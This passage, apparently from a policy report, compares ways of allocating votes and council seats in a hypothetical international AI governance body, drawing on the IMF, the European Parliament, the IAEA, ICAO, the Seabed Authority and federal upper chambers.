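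Even with perfect data, members would have to decide which country to credit with a data centre's capacity. If an American company owns a data centre in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese company, a rule based on location credits Malaysia, one based on ownership credits the United States, and one based on use credits China. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China gets roughly a fifth of its AI computing power from remote access to data centres abroad. Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Votes based on ownership would therefore depend largely on where a few companies have their headquarters.

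There is a precedent for basing votes on use at Intelsat, which ran communications satellites and based each member's votes on its use of the system. Intelsat could observe traffic on its own satellites, but an AI body would have to find out who was renting chips from private firms all over the world.

A member could also use export controls to reduce a rival's votes. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for supplying advanced chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. If votes were based on the computing capacity each member uses, a rule like this would also affect voting shares. In the example body, if C's export controls cut A's capacity by a fifth, A's share would fall from 15% to 12.4% and C's would rise from 70% to 72.2% without C building anything.

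If votes are based on AI capacity, their distribution also depends on how capacity is measured. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li measured how much work chips could do when running AI agents. World capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year by this measure, but 2.6-fold by the ordinary measure of computing power. Members with the newest chips would presumably prefer Li's measure.

Basing votes on AI capacity might make members more honest about how many chips they have. A body that limits computing power gives its members a reason to hide chips, but if declared chips earned votes, a member that hid some would have fewer votes. That would matter little to a member that already had a secure majority or cared more about its secret project than about votes.

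### Whether rewarding capacity would encourage a race

If votes are allocated by AI capacity, a member that wants more influence has to build capacity faster than the others. In the example, C has 70 units and the other five members have 30 in total. To end C's majority, those five would have to more than double their combined capacity, to 70 units, while C added none.

A member would have to keep adding capacity even to maintain its share. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI. If B added nothing for a year while the group's total grew at that rate, B's share would drop from 8% to 2.4%. Growth shows little sign of stopping. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The treaty could fix each member's votes at the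 founding, which would remove the incentive to build, but the weights would be badly out of date within a year or two.

Votes would probably be a minor motive for building AI capacity, since countries and companies already have strong commercial and military ones. Bessent, for example, describes AI as a strategic contest with China. The incentive is a more serious problem for a body meant to slow AI development, because the rule would penalise members for cooperating. If A alone halved its capacity at the body's request, its vote share would fall from 15% to 8.1%, and any member that ignored the request would gain.

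Okolo and Raji also object on principle, arguing that the countries and companies with the most resources already dominate AI governance and that this dominance helps them stay ahead. Basing votes on AI capacity would write that advantage into a treaty. Supporters can reply that a body without the leading AI powers would control very little. That is a strong reason to give those powers some protection against being outvoted, but it does not require their votes to rise with their capacity.

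### Combining several bases

A formula can average several measures so that no single one determines voting power. Schwartzberg proposed giving each UN member a voting weight equal to the average of its shares of world population, UN budget contributions and UN membership, the last of which is the same for every member. Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* describes a later version that replaces budget contributions with economic output.

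An AI body could use computing capacity as the middle term. In the example, this would give C 33.6% of the votes, A 29.2%, B 14.2%, D 8.9%, E 8.1% and F 6.0%. No member has sole control, but disproportionality is 30.6, worse than under square roots. C, D and E could carry a decision together with only 25.6% of the people. Averaging also weakens the incentive to build capacity without removing it, because each extra percentage point of a member's capacity share still adds a third of a point to its vote share.

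O'Neill and Peleg prefer to keep the measures separate. Under their "voting by count and account", a proposal needs both a majority of the members and a majority of the weighted votes. They compare it to a parliament with two houses and note that a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia used it. If the example body weighted votes by population, A would need three partners to pass a proposal and could no longer do so alone. The smallest share of the population that could pass a proposal would rise from 56% to 68%. If the body weighted votes by AI capacity, C would also need three partners, but C, D, E and F could still pass a proposal with 26% of the population. In both cases the dominant member would keep a veto.

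### What the public prefers

In *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations*, Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera report a 2019 survey on such rules in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States. Respondents chose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in nine features, such as who the delegates are and whether decisions are binding. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much each feature raised or lowered a design's appeal.

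LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* (2022) reports that respondents generally wanted the UN to keep its authority or gain more. The least popular option in every country surveyed was to make decisions binding only on states that accept them. Respondents also liked the idea of a second chamber, and preferred directly elected representatives to national parliamentarians as its members.

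Under all the rules compared above, a government casts its country's votes as a block. If votes were allocated by population but cast by directly elected delegates, a country's votes could be split. For example, if A's delegates split 60 to 40 on a proposal, the larger group would have 33.6% of the total vote, and A would no longer control the result. However, some governments would not allow free elections for such a chamber.

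Opinion on vetoes partly followed national interest. In Democracy Without Borders' *International survey*, Ghassim reports that people in China, Russia and the United States on average wanted to keep their governments' Security Council vetoes. People in the other three countries were less supportive, though both groups favoured extending the veto to other important states. The survey was about the UN in general, so respondents might answer differently about an AI body, especially one that could restrict companies in their own country.

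Governments are likely to follow their national interest even more closely when they negotiate a charter. If each member of the example body wanted only the largest possible share of the votes, A would choose population, B square roots, C computing capacity, and D, E and F equal votes. No rule would be the first choice of a majority, but the square-root rule would be the first or second choice of all six members. If the governments voted on the rules in pairs, with one vote each, square roots would beat both population and capacity by five to one and tie with equal votes at three to three.

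## Guaranteeing small members a minimum: floors and upper chambers

If votes are allocated by population, F has 0.4% of the votes in the example body, and its government would have little reason to join. A treaty can give F more weight by adding the same number of votes to every member's total, setting a minimum number of seats, or creating a second chamber in which states have equal votes. All three reduce the weight of larger members, some far more than others.

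### Basic votes at the IMF

Every IMF member has the same number of basic votes. It also gets one vote for every 100,000 special drawing rights (the IMF's unit of account) in its quota, which is the sum it pays in.

The treaty originally gave each member 250 basic votes. Quotas grew over the following decades while each member's basic votes stayed at 250, and the IMF (2008) reports that the basic votes of all members together fell from 11% of total votes to 2%. The members then agreed to triple basic votes to 750 each and to guarantee a fixed share of total votes instead of a fixed number. Under the amendment, which the Irish Statute Book reprints, members divide 5.502% of all votes equally, so their basic votes now rise whenever quotas do.

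Basic votes raise the share of Ethiopia, a poor country, from about 0.06% of IMF quotas to 0.09% of votes. Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs and 4,459 votes, according to Yaregal (2026), in *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota*. The quota accounts for 3,007 of those votes, so the other 1,452 are basic votes.

The same article describes a planned 50% rise in quotas. If basic votes stayed at 1,452 each, their combined share would drop from 5.5% to about 3.7% once every member had paid. Under the percentage rule, each member's basic votes would rise to roughly 2,180. However, each member's share of the basic votes still shrinks when new members join, because all members divide the same 5.502% equally.

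Basic votes, which are divided equally among IMF members, take little voting power from large members. After the 2008 reform, the United States was due to have 17.67% of quotas and 16.73% of votes. Some governments and researchers want to restore basic votes to their original 11% of the total. That would reduce the US share of votes from today's 16.5% to about 15.6%, still enough to block decisions that need an 85% majority.

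It would also reduce China's share, from 6.08% to about 5.8%, although China already has far fewer votes than its economy would justify. *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025) concludes that raising basic votes alone would help the vast majority of developing countries but penalise China, which probably makes it politically unfeasible. The paper recommends combining it with a larger quota for China. Giving every member the same number of extra votes reduces the share of every member of above-average size, including those that the main formula already under-represents.

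Basic votes also go to small rich countries, and San Marino gets as many as Chad. The IMF (2026) has since adopted guiding principles for protecting the quota shares of its poorest members in future reforms. A drafter who wants to help poor countries, rather than small ones in general, needs a guarantee like this that is based on poverty.

The World Bank also has basic votes. When its members debated raising them in 2008, one option was to double them to 5.55% of the total, according to DIIS (2011). The Bank's investment insurance agency uses "parity votes" to give developed and developing countries equal totals as groups, according to Forethought. These guarantee the weaker group half the votes, but don't guarantee any particular share to its individual members.

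### A minimum for some or a base for everyone

The EU treaty gives each member state at least six and at most 96 seats in the European Parliament, which can have no more than 751 members. Between those limits, seats must follow degressive proportionality, meaning that larger states get more seats but each of their members represents more people. The European Council (2023) set the current total at 720 seats, ranging from 96 for Germany to six each for Cyprus, Luxembourg and Malta. A German member represents about nine times as many people as a Maltese one.

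A minimum helps only members that would otherwise fall below it. A base goes to every member, as the IMF's basic votes do, and the remaining votes are divided by population. The table applies several versions to the example body, with a total of 100 votes, before rounding. The last three columns use the measures from the previous section.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | F | Disproportionality | Votes per inhabitant, F against A | Smallest population able to win |
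|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population only | 56.0 | 18.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 56% |
| Base of 5.5% in total, as at the IMF | 53.8 | 17.9 | 14.1 | 8.5 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 3 to 1 | 56% |
| Minimum of 5 | 52.5 | 16.9 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 13 to 1 | 56% |
| Base of 5 each, 70 by population | 44.2 | 17.6 | 14.8 | 10.6 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 12.2 | 17 to 1 | 44% |
| Minimum of 5, maximum of 40 | 40.0 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 16.0 | 18 to 1 | 40% |

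The minimum of five gives F nearly as many votes as the base of five does, while departing only half as far from proportionality. But under the minimum, E gets no more votes than F despite having nine times its population. Under the base, E keeps an advantage over F, and C and D also gain. Almost all of these gains come from A's share, and A loses its majority.

Compared with the minimum alone, adding the maximum moves 12.5 votes from A to B, C and D, while E and F gain nothing. A drafter who adds a maximum to protect small members will therefore mostly help the middle-sized ones.

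For a base, the cost follows from a short formula. If the base makes up a share *s* of all votes, and *n* members divide it equally, then a member with population share *p* has the vote share

*v* = *s*/*n* + (1 − *s*) × *p*

The gap between *v* and *p* is then *s* times the gap under equal votes, and the whole index scales the same way. Equal votes gave the example body a disproportionality of 40.7, so a base of 30% gives 0.3 × 40.7 = 12.2. Negotiators can use this to calculate the disproportionality of any proposed base. In the example, A loses its majority once the base exceeds about 15% of the votes.

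### Turning fractions into whole votes

Seats have to be whole numbers, and so do votes in most treaties. One common way to round them is the largest remainders method. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026) describes how Italy uses it to distribute 245 parliamentary seats. Each party first gets the whole-number part of its entitlement, and the remaining seats go to the parties with the largest decimal parts.

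For the base of five, the whole-number parts are 44, 17, 14, 10, 7 and 5, which add up to 97 votes. C has the largest remainder (0.8), followed by B and D (0.6 each), so each of them gets one of the three remaining votes. The result is 44, 18, 15, 11, 7 and 5.

Largest remainders never gives a member less than its entitlement rounded down or more than its entitlement rounded up. But it can move votes in the wrong direction when populations change. Suppose A grows by 22 million people, B grows by 100,000, and E does not grow. B's remainder falls just below E's, so B loses a vote to E. The United States stopped using this method to apportion House seats among the states in 1901 because of such paradoxes, according to *Monotone Randomized Apportionment* (2024). The same paper cites a proof by the mathematicians Michel Balinski and Peyton Young that any method that always stays within one seat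 of the exact entitlement will sometimes move seats in the wrong direction.

Divisor methods avoid the paradox. They divide every population by the same number, round the results by a fixed rule and adjust the divisor until the votes add up to the required total. With rounding down, the example body's votes would be 45, 18, 15, 10, 7 and 5, so A would have one more vote and D one fewer. The treaty should name the rounding method because, with so few members, a single vote can matter and the members will know in advance who would get it.

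### The Cambridge Compromise

The European Parliament has no formula for dividing its seats among member states, so governments bargain over them before each election. In 2011 its constitutional affairs committee asked a group of seven mathematicians and one political scientist for a method that would be durable, transparent and politically impartial. *European Apportionment via the Cambridge Compromise* (Grimmett, 2011), written by the group's director, describes the resulting method, the Cambridge Compromise.

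Each state gets a base of five seats plus a number proportional to its population, rounded up, with a maximum of 96:

seats = min(5 + *p*/*d*, 96), rounded up

Here *p* is the state's population and *d* is a divisor, the same for all states, chosen so that the seats add up to the required total. In 2011 the total was 751 seats and *d* was 819,000. Denmark had about 5.53 million people, so its figure was 5 + 6.76 = 11.76, which rounds up to 12. Germany's figure was 104.9, which rounds up to 105, so the cap reduced its allocation by nine seats.

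A base of five seats with upward rounding guarantees each state the six seats that the treaty requires. A base of six with ordinary rounding would do the same, but the group found it too fragile because 8,000 more people would have given Malta a seventh seat.

The group also found that rounding can violate the strict definition of degressive proportionality. Rounding gave France 85 seats and Italy 79, so each French member represented slightly fewer people than each Italian one, although France is larger. For some sets of populations, no allocation in whole seats can satisfy the strict definition. The group proposed applying the test before rounding, and the European Council's 2023 decision defines degressive proportionality that way.

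The formula itself was not adopted. By Grimmett's figures, 16 of the 27 member states would have lost seats and only six would have gained them. France would have gained 11, while Portugal, Hungary and the Czech Republic would each have lost four. Representatives of several medium-sized countries were "particularly implacable", and any change needed every government's agreement. Some members of the Parliament argued that the group should have looked for a curve that fitted the existing distribution of seats. Grimmett replied that it is best not to use mathematics to legitimise political deals.

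That dispute remains unresolved. *Degressive representation of Member States in the European Parliament 2019-2024* (2018) reports that the committee considered four methods in 2017, including the Cambridge Compromise, and accepted none. It describes the loss of seats as a major political obstacle. In 2024, a European Parliament committee draft acknowledged that the Parliament had still not proposed a method, although the European Council had repeatedly asked for one and wanted it by the end of 2026.

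The formula failed more because of its timing than because of its design. The method is not hard to understand, since *Composition of the European Parliament* (Pukelsheim, 2024) explains it as a combination of "one state, one vote" and "one person, one vote". But it came when every state already had seats to lose. The founders of a new AI body would have no seats yet, so they could adopt such a formula much more easily in the first treaty than in a later reform.

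### What a floor costs as membership grows

In a chamber of fixed size, a minimum number of seats per member takes up a larger share of the total with each new member. The EU's 27 states are each guaranteed six seats in the European Parliament, which makes 162 seats, or 22.5% of the current 720. If the six Western Balkan countries hoping to join were admitted, the guarantee would cover 198 seats, about 26% of the Parliament's maximum of 751.

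*Impact of Western Balkan Accession on the European Parliament* (Subotić and Dimitrov, 2026) simulates one way to give the new members seats, in which large states bear most of the losses. Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland each lose two or three seats, and many small states lose none. Montenegro, with 630,000 people, gets six seats.

The Cambridge group discussed two ways to limit this. One was to cap guaranteed seats at a fixed proportion of the chamber, for instance 25%, which would keep the minimum at six for up to 31 states and lower it to five for 32 to 37. The other was to set the base at 135 divided by the number of states, so that it would shrink a little with each accession. The group did not choose between them.

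A worldwide body would reach this limit immediately. If all 193 UN members joined an organisation with 1,000 votes, a floor of one vote each would take up 19.3% of the total, and a floor of five would take up 96.5%. Either the total has to be large or the floor has to be very small. Setting the guarantee as a percentage of all votes, as the IMF now does, is safer than setting it as a number of votes per member.

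### Upper chambers

Many federations allocate lower-house seats by population and protect small states in an upper house. If laws need the consent of both houses, small states have a strong position while lower-house seats stay proportional to population.

The United States, Australia and Switzerland give their states or cantons equal seats in their upper chambers, with a few exceptions. In Germany's Bundesrat, each state has at least three votes, rising to four above two million inhabitants, five above six million and six above seven million. Its members come from the state governments, and each state must cast its votes as a block, as in most international organisations. Canada's Senate allocates seats mainly by region. Ontario and Quebec have 24 seats each, as do the three Maritime provinces combined and the four western provinces combined. Newfoundland and Labrador has six, and the three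 northern territories have one each.

The ratios below are rounded and come from the latest censuses or official estimates. They leave out the Australian and Canadian territories.

| Chamber | Seats or votes | Largest against smallest population | Highest against lowest population per seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Senate | 2 per state | 69 to 1 (California, Wyoming) | 69 to 1 |
| Swiss Council of States | 2 per canton, 1 for each of six former half-cantons | 97 to 1 (Zurich, Appenzell Innerrhoden) | 48 to 1 |
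| Canadian Senate | 24 per region, divided among provinces | 92 to 1 (Ontario, Prince Edward Island) | 22 to 1 (British Columbia, Prince Edward Island) |
| Australian Senate | 12 per state | 15 to 1 (New South Wales, Tasmania) | 15 to 1 |
| German Bundesrat | 3 to 6 per state | 26 to 1 (North Rhine-Westphalia, Bremen) | 13 to 1 |

Representation in Australia's upper chamber looks only moderately unequal because its states differ less in size. The 26 smallest US states hold a majority of Senate seats with less than a fifth of the country's population. The most populous UN member has more than 100,000 times as many people as the least populous, so equal seats would produce far greater inequality in a worldwide body than in any of these federations.

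Graded votes can be almost as disproportionate as equal votes. If the example body gave A and B six votes each, C five, D and E four each, and F three, disproportionality would be 34.6, compared with 40.7 under equal votes. A range of three to six is too narrow for populations that differ by a factor of 140.

Canada's regional formula has made representation increasingly unequal, because the west has grown much faster than the Maritimes. British Columbia now has more than six times New Brunswick's population but six senators to New Brunswick's ten. When a constitution assigns fixed numbers of seats to named regions, the allocation continues to reflect the politics of the time it was written.

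### How a floor in one chamber spreads to another

Since 1915, Canada's constitution has also guaranteed each province at least as many members in the lower house, the House of Commons, as it has senators. Prince Edward Island, which was about to drop to three members, has had four ever since, though its population would now entitle it to two.

Other provinces wanted similar protection. A 1985 law promised that no province would fall below the number of seats it had at that time, and a 2022 law moved the baseline to the parliament elected in 2019, mainly so that Quebec would not lose a seat. Under these guarantees, Parliament could make room for the growing provinces only by enlarging the House. A 2011 law led to 30 new seats, 27 of them for Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta.

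In Canada's redistribution after the 2021 census, population alone would have given the ten provinces 318 seats. The guarantees added 22, spread over seven provinces. They began as a protection for the smallest province, Prince Edward Island, but it received only two of the added seats, while Quebec, the second largest, received seven.

Australia's constitution guarantees at least five seats in the House of Representatives, the lower house, to each of the six states that formed the federation in 1901. Only Tasmania benefits now, since its population would give it about three. The constitution also requires the House to be, as nearly as practicable, twice the size of the Senate. When Parliament raised the number of senators per state from ten to twelve in 1984, the House had to grow too, from 125 seats to 148.

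Drafters of a charter with both an assembly and a council can avoid these effects by keeping the two guarantees separate. A clause giving every member at least as many votes in the assembly as on the council would look harmless but could have the same effects as the Canadian rule. Such a mistake is harder to undo if the charter protects the floor from amendment.

### Whether over-represented members get more money

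Votes matter to small members partly because they may affect how an organisation spends its money. A simple comparison of spending in large and small states cannot show whether extra votes bring extra spending, because small states are often poorer or more rural and may receive more for that reason.

*Equal Votes, Equal Money* (Ansolabehere, Gerber and Snyder, 2002) avoids this problem by comparing the money that US counties received from their state governments before and after court-ordered redistricting. Until the 1960s, many state legislatures had districts of very unequal population. The Supreme Court then forced the states to redraw them, which changed the representation of many counties within a few years, for reasons unrelated to their needs. Over-represented counties had received more money per person, and most of that advantage disappeared once districts were equal. The paper estimates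 that the change moved about $7 billion a year from formerly over-represented counties to formerly under-represented ones.

The economist Brian Knight's *Legislative Representation, Bargaining Power and the Distribution of Federal Funds* (2008) compares how the two chambers of the US Congress funded local projects in spending bills between 1995 and 2003. Small states did better in the Senate than in the House. A state has the same needs whichever chamber is spending the money, so the difference is more likely to reflect representation. Knight attributes it to small states having more senators per person on the committees that write the bills, and to their votes being cheap to win, because a project that is large for Wyoming costs little in a federal budget.

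Jonathan Rodden's *Strength in Numbers?* (2002) compared EU member states' votes per person with the net transfers they received from 1977 to 1999. States with more votes per person received more money per person. This evidence is weaker than the American evidence because no court suddenly changed the EU's votes and there were at most 15 members. Some small members may also have had other advantages.

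These studies are good evidence that members benefit from being over-represented. They concern legislatures that divide up budgets, so they apply most directly to an AI body that would fund computing centres or share out access to chips. A body that only set safety rules would have little to hand out, though small members could still trade their votes for favours elsewhere. This also assumes that a small member's votes can change results, which depends on the decision threshold.

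### Whether states should count equally

In *Federalist* No. 62 (1788), an essay defending the US Constitution, James Madison wrote that giving each state an equal vote in the Senate recognised the sovereignty the states had kept and helped preserve it. Another benefit, he wrote, was that no law could pass without the agreement of a majority of the people and then of a majority of the states. Madison had opposed the rule at the convention that wrote the Constitution, and in the essay he described it as a concession needed to win the small states' agreement, and a lesser evil than having no union.

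James Wilson, a delegate from Pennsylvania, had argued the opposite at the 1787 Constitutional Convention. He asked of the government they were forming, "Is it for men, or for the imaginary beings called States?" On this view, a state has no interests apart from those of its inhabitants, and giving a small state's citizens many times the voting weight of others treats people unequally.

The argument for equality is stronger between countries than within one. American states cannot leave the union, but a country can refuse to join an AI body or withdraw from it, and its government will have to carry out the body's decisions. Wilson's objection still applies to decisions that affect people directly. If an AI body approved a dangerous system, the harm would fall on individuals, and far more of them live in A than in F.

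Madison also argued against equal votes on the ground that the large states had no common interest that would lead them to combine against the small ones. He told the convention that the real division was between states that depended on slavery and those that did not. Size may be just as poor a guide to whom a floor should protect in an AI body. On a proposal to share access to chips, A would probably vote with F against C, which has most of the computing capacity. A floor for small members gives F a few more votes in that dispute but takes votes from A, F's strongest ally.

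## Filling a council that is too small for every member

Most councils of global organisations have between 15 and 40 seats, because larger groups find it hard to negotiate a text or meet at short notice. A small member may therefore have no place on the council, even if it has a floor in the assembly. Founders need a rule for choosing some members over others. Existing organisations have reserved seats for named states, technical leaders, states with a particular role or interest, and groups of states that share one representative.

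### Permanent seats: the UN Security Council

The UN Charter names five permanent members of the Security Council: China, France, Russia (originally the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom and the United States. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and none may serve two terms in a row. Five of the ten come from Africa and Asia, two from Latin America and the Caribbean, two from the Western group and one from Eastern Europe.

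Permanent members of the UN Security Council have more experience as well as the veto, because elected members must leave soon after learning how the Council works. The other 188 states compete for the five seats that open each year. If they took equal turns, each would serve about once every 38 years. In practice, Japan and Brazil have served many times, and more than 50 states have never served.

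Naming the permanent members in the charter is the easiest rule to apply, but the list cannot adjust when power shifts. The UN Security Council's permanent members still reflect the outcome of the Second World War. They include no African or Latin American state, and they do not include India, the most populous country. An AI charter that gave permanent seats to today's leading states would have the same problem much sooner. A state that fell behind would keep its seat until the members amended the charter, and if the charter copied the UN's rules, that state could veto the amendment.

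### Seats for the most advanced: the IAEA

The IAEA's Statute reserves some Board of Governors seats for states that fit a description, rather than for named states. Each year the outgoing Board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", a criterion that includes producing raw materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas, and the Board adds the most advanced member from any area not represented among the ten. The General Conference elects another 22 members to the Board for two-year terms, almost all of them by area.

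The Board now has 13 designated members out of 35, but the Statute does not fix the number of designated seats. The ten leaders come from five of the eight areas, so the other three areas get one designated seat each. If all ten came from one area, there would be 17 designated seats.

In practice this rule has protected the states that were there first, although in principle it should keep up with technology. According to the membership lists in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), the ten states that held the "most advanced" seats in 1957 also held them in 1973, alongside West Germany and Italy. The United States remarked in 1969 that the Board already had "11 de facto permanent members". When China joined in 1984, the members enlarged the top group from nine to ten so that no state had to leave.

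The Board has also departed from the test for political reasons. In 1977 it designated Egypt instead of South Africa, which had a more advanced nuclear industry but was isolated because of apartheid.

About 167 members have no designated seat and compete for 11 vacancies a year, so if they took equal turns, each would get a seat about once every 15 years. States that belong to no regional group cannot stand for election. Mayhew counts 12 of these "arealess" states in 2026, down from 17 in 2023. No group has to accept a new member, and the IAEA's staff cannot assign a state to a group. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, tried for more than 30 years to join a group. The Far East group admitted Kazakhstan only after it announced that it would run against the Philippines for a seat in 2025. A charter that elects council members by region should assign every member to a region from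 the start and specify how a new member gets one.

### Categories of state at ICAO

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets rules for international flights, lets all its members decide which states are leaders. ICAO's *Supporting Documentation for the Election of Four Additional Member States* (2026) describes three categories of council seats: for states "of chief importance in air transport", for states that contribute most to air navigation facilities, and for states that ensure every major region has a place. The Assembly votes on each category by secret ballot. A state chooses which category to stand in, and if it loses, it can try the next.

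In 2025 the Assembly elected 10, 12 and 14 states in the three categories. An amendment then enlarged the Council from 36 seats to 40. In November 2026 Ethiopia and Türkiye won two of the four new seats with 133 votes each, and Oman and Indonesia won the other two, according to allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes*.

Countries can move between these categories without a change to the definitions. China was in the second category for decades and moved to the first in 2004, when the Assembly added a place to it. But the adjustment is slow. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar have some of the largest international airlines, yet ICAO's 2025 results list both in the regional category.

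Elections also let members punish a state for its conduct. Russia sat in the first category for decades, but it failed to win a seat in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Ukrinform's *Russia fails to win back seat on ICAO governing council* reports that it failed again in 2025, in the first two categories. Both times the Assembly left one place in the first category empty and moved it to the third. An AI assembly with this power could keep a state that leads AI development off the council, which might satisfy most members but would make it harder to get that state to comply.

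Cost is another obstacle for small states. ICAO's Council meets for most of the year, and each member must pay for a permanent delegation in Montréal. Some neighbouring states share a seat by rotation, which spreads the cost.

### Interest groups and chambers at the Seabed Authority

The International Seabed Authority has to balance states that want seabed minerals against states that sell the same minerals from their own mines. Its Council has 36 members in five groups, which the Authority defines in *The Council* as follows. The last column is calculated from the 2026 membership, assuming that everyone votes.

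| Group | Seats | Who qualifies | Votes against that block a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | Large consumers or importers of the minerals | 3 of 4 |
| B | 4 | Four of the eight largest investors in seabed mining | 3 of 4 |
| C | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals | 3 of 4 |
| D | 6 | Developing states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states | 11 of 20, counted together with the developing states in E |
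| E | 18 | States chosen to balance the regions | See D |

If consensus fails, most important decisions need two thirds of the votes, and no chamber may have a majority against the decision. Groups A, B and C are each a chamber, and the developing states in D and E form a fourth. Three large importers can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members support. The four richer states in group E (Norway, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom in 2026) vote but do not belong to a chamber.

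Under the 1994 agreement that created the system, there are four chambers, and a chamber can block an ordinary decision only if a majority of its members oppose it. Some secondary accounts describe the rule differently. *Towards the abyss*, a report on seabed mining, counts five chambers, and Forethought writes that all four chambers must vote in favour.

The rule is different for mining applications that the Authority's expert commission has recommended. The Council can reject one only with two thirds of the votes and a majority in every chamber, so it cannot reject an application that two of the four investor states support. If an AI body copied this rule for large training runs, refusing a run would be almost impossible once its experts had recommended approval, because two states with big AI companies could block the refusal.

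Some groups adjust faster than others. Group A's membership can change with the market because it is based on trade and consumption figures from the last five years. But the group also reserves a seat for the state that had the largest economy when the underlying convention took effect in 1994. That state is the United States, and the seat stays reserved for it even if another economy overtakes it. The United States has never joined, so Italy has promised to give up its own seat if the United States does.

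Regional groups at the International Seabed Authority have found informal ways to fit more states into its 36-seat council. They agreed on regional quotas that add up to 37, so every region except Eastern Europe takes turns giving up a seat. That region may then send a state that can speak but not vote. Ten of the 18 states elected in July 2026 were due to hand their seats to another state for part of the four-year term (International Seabed Authority, 2026).

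An AI body could define groups in a similar way, such as the largest users of AI, the largest investors in computing capacity and the main suppliers of chips. This would protect a state with a crucial role even if its population and budget were small. But each protected group would get a blocking power that is hard to take away when its role becomes less important.

### Shared directors at the IMF and the World Bank

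The IMF and the World Bank each have 25 executive directors, who together represent every member. The largest members each have their own director, while the others form constituencies, groups of states that elect one director together. A director casts the votes of the whole constituency and cannot split them, even if its members disagree.

No member is formally left out, but a small member may have little control over its own votes. Canada's director at the IMF also represents Ireland and a group of Caribbean states, and Canada has more votes than the others combined. Three directors represent more than 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

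Suppose the example body allocates votes by the square root of population, and D, E and F share a director. D has 13.6% of the votes and the other two have 12.1% together, so D can choose the director, who casts all 25.7%. If every member voted separately, A and D would fall just short of a majority. With the shared director, they have 61.6%, enough to pass a proposal that B, C, E and F all oppose. Allowing directors to split their votes would prevent this.

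Constituencies adapt more easily than the other systems. A director's voting weight changes whenever its members' weights do, and states can regroup before the next election without amending the treaty. Constituencies are therefore a good choice for an AI body that already has weighted votes, provided small members can change constituency.

### "Most advanced in AI" as a legal test

A test for council seats can be less precise than a formula for votes because it only has to rank members. The United States and China would probably take the first two places on almost any measure. Most disputes would be about the last few reserved seats. The test would also create less incentive to build more AI capacity than a vote formula would, since the incentive would mainly affect states close to the cut-off.

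The test still needs a criterion, such as where companies train the strongest models, who owns the computing capacity or where the leading researchers work. The IAEA's wording covers producers of raw materials as well as operators of reactors. A similar clause for AI would help South Korea, which makes memory chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it would probably get no seat.

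Vague wording can also lead to a court case. The treaty that founded the UN's maritime organisation reserved at least eight of the 14 places on its safety committee for the "largest ship-owning nations". In 1959 the organisation's assembly did not elect Liberia and Panama, which ranked third and eighth by registered tonnage, because foreigners owned most of the ships under their flags. The International Court of Justice advised in 1960 that the assembly had broken the treaty, and that registered tonnage was the right measure. An AI treaty could lead to a similar dispute over whether a data centre in Malaysia owned by an American company counts towards Malaysia's total or America's.

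The IAEA's members tried for decades to define "most advanced". In 1956 Egypt argued that states claiming a seat on technical grounds should prove their superiority. In 1982 Spain proposed ranking them by nuclear generating capacity, using figures the agency would verify. In 1988 a working group compared six ways to share out seats, including by population, research capability and financial contributions, and concluded that relying on any single factor was futile. In the 1990s an expert group largely agreed on a list of criteria but not on how to weight them. Mayhew finds no comparable attempt since.

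By then the members knew which weights would help them. The founders of an AI body should therefore set the indicators and weights in the first treaty, before any member has a seat to defend, rather than leave them to the council.

Who applies the definition matters as much as the definition itself. At the IAEA, the outgoing council decides, so its members rule on their own seats. At ICAO, the assembly votes, so a state can lose for reasons unrelated to technology. The International Labour Organization (ILO) has a better procedure for its ten seats for states "of chief industrial importance". An impartial committee considers which states qualify before the governing body decides, and a state that disagrees can appeal to the full conference. An AI charter could go further by having independent experts publish a ranking of states every two years and requiring the council to follow it unless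 a large majority of the assembly objects. The experts would need access to company data.

### Dividing 12 seats among regions

Dividing seats among regions means deciding whether to count states or people. The calculation below uses WAICO's members as an example. It is hypothetical, because every member has a seat on WAICO's actual council.

SESEC's August 2026 list has 37 members in four regions. The table divides a hypothetical 12-seat council among the regions by largest remainders, first by number of states and then by population, using rounded UN estimates for 2025.

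| Region | States | Exact share of 12 seats | Seats | Population (millions) | Exact share of 12 seats | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 16 | 5.19 | 5 | 2,490 | 9.0 | 9 |
| Africa | 13 | 4.22 | 4 | 550 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 5 | 1.62 | 2 | 260 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Europe | 3 | 0.97 | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 |

When states count equally, the regions get 5, 4, 2 and 1 seats. Europe and Latin America get the two seats left over after rounding down. Between 31% and 40% of the states in each region have a seat.

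Allocating seats by population gives 9, 2, 1 and 0. Asia gains four seats, mostly because China's population alone would entitle it to five. China can occupy only one of these, so the others go to its neighbours. More than half of the Asian states would therefore sit on the council, compared with two of the 13 African states. Excluding China's population would give 7, 3, 2 and 0.

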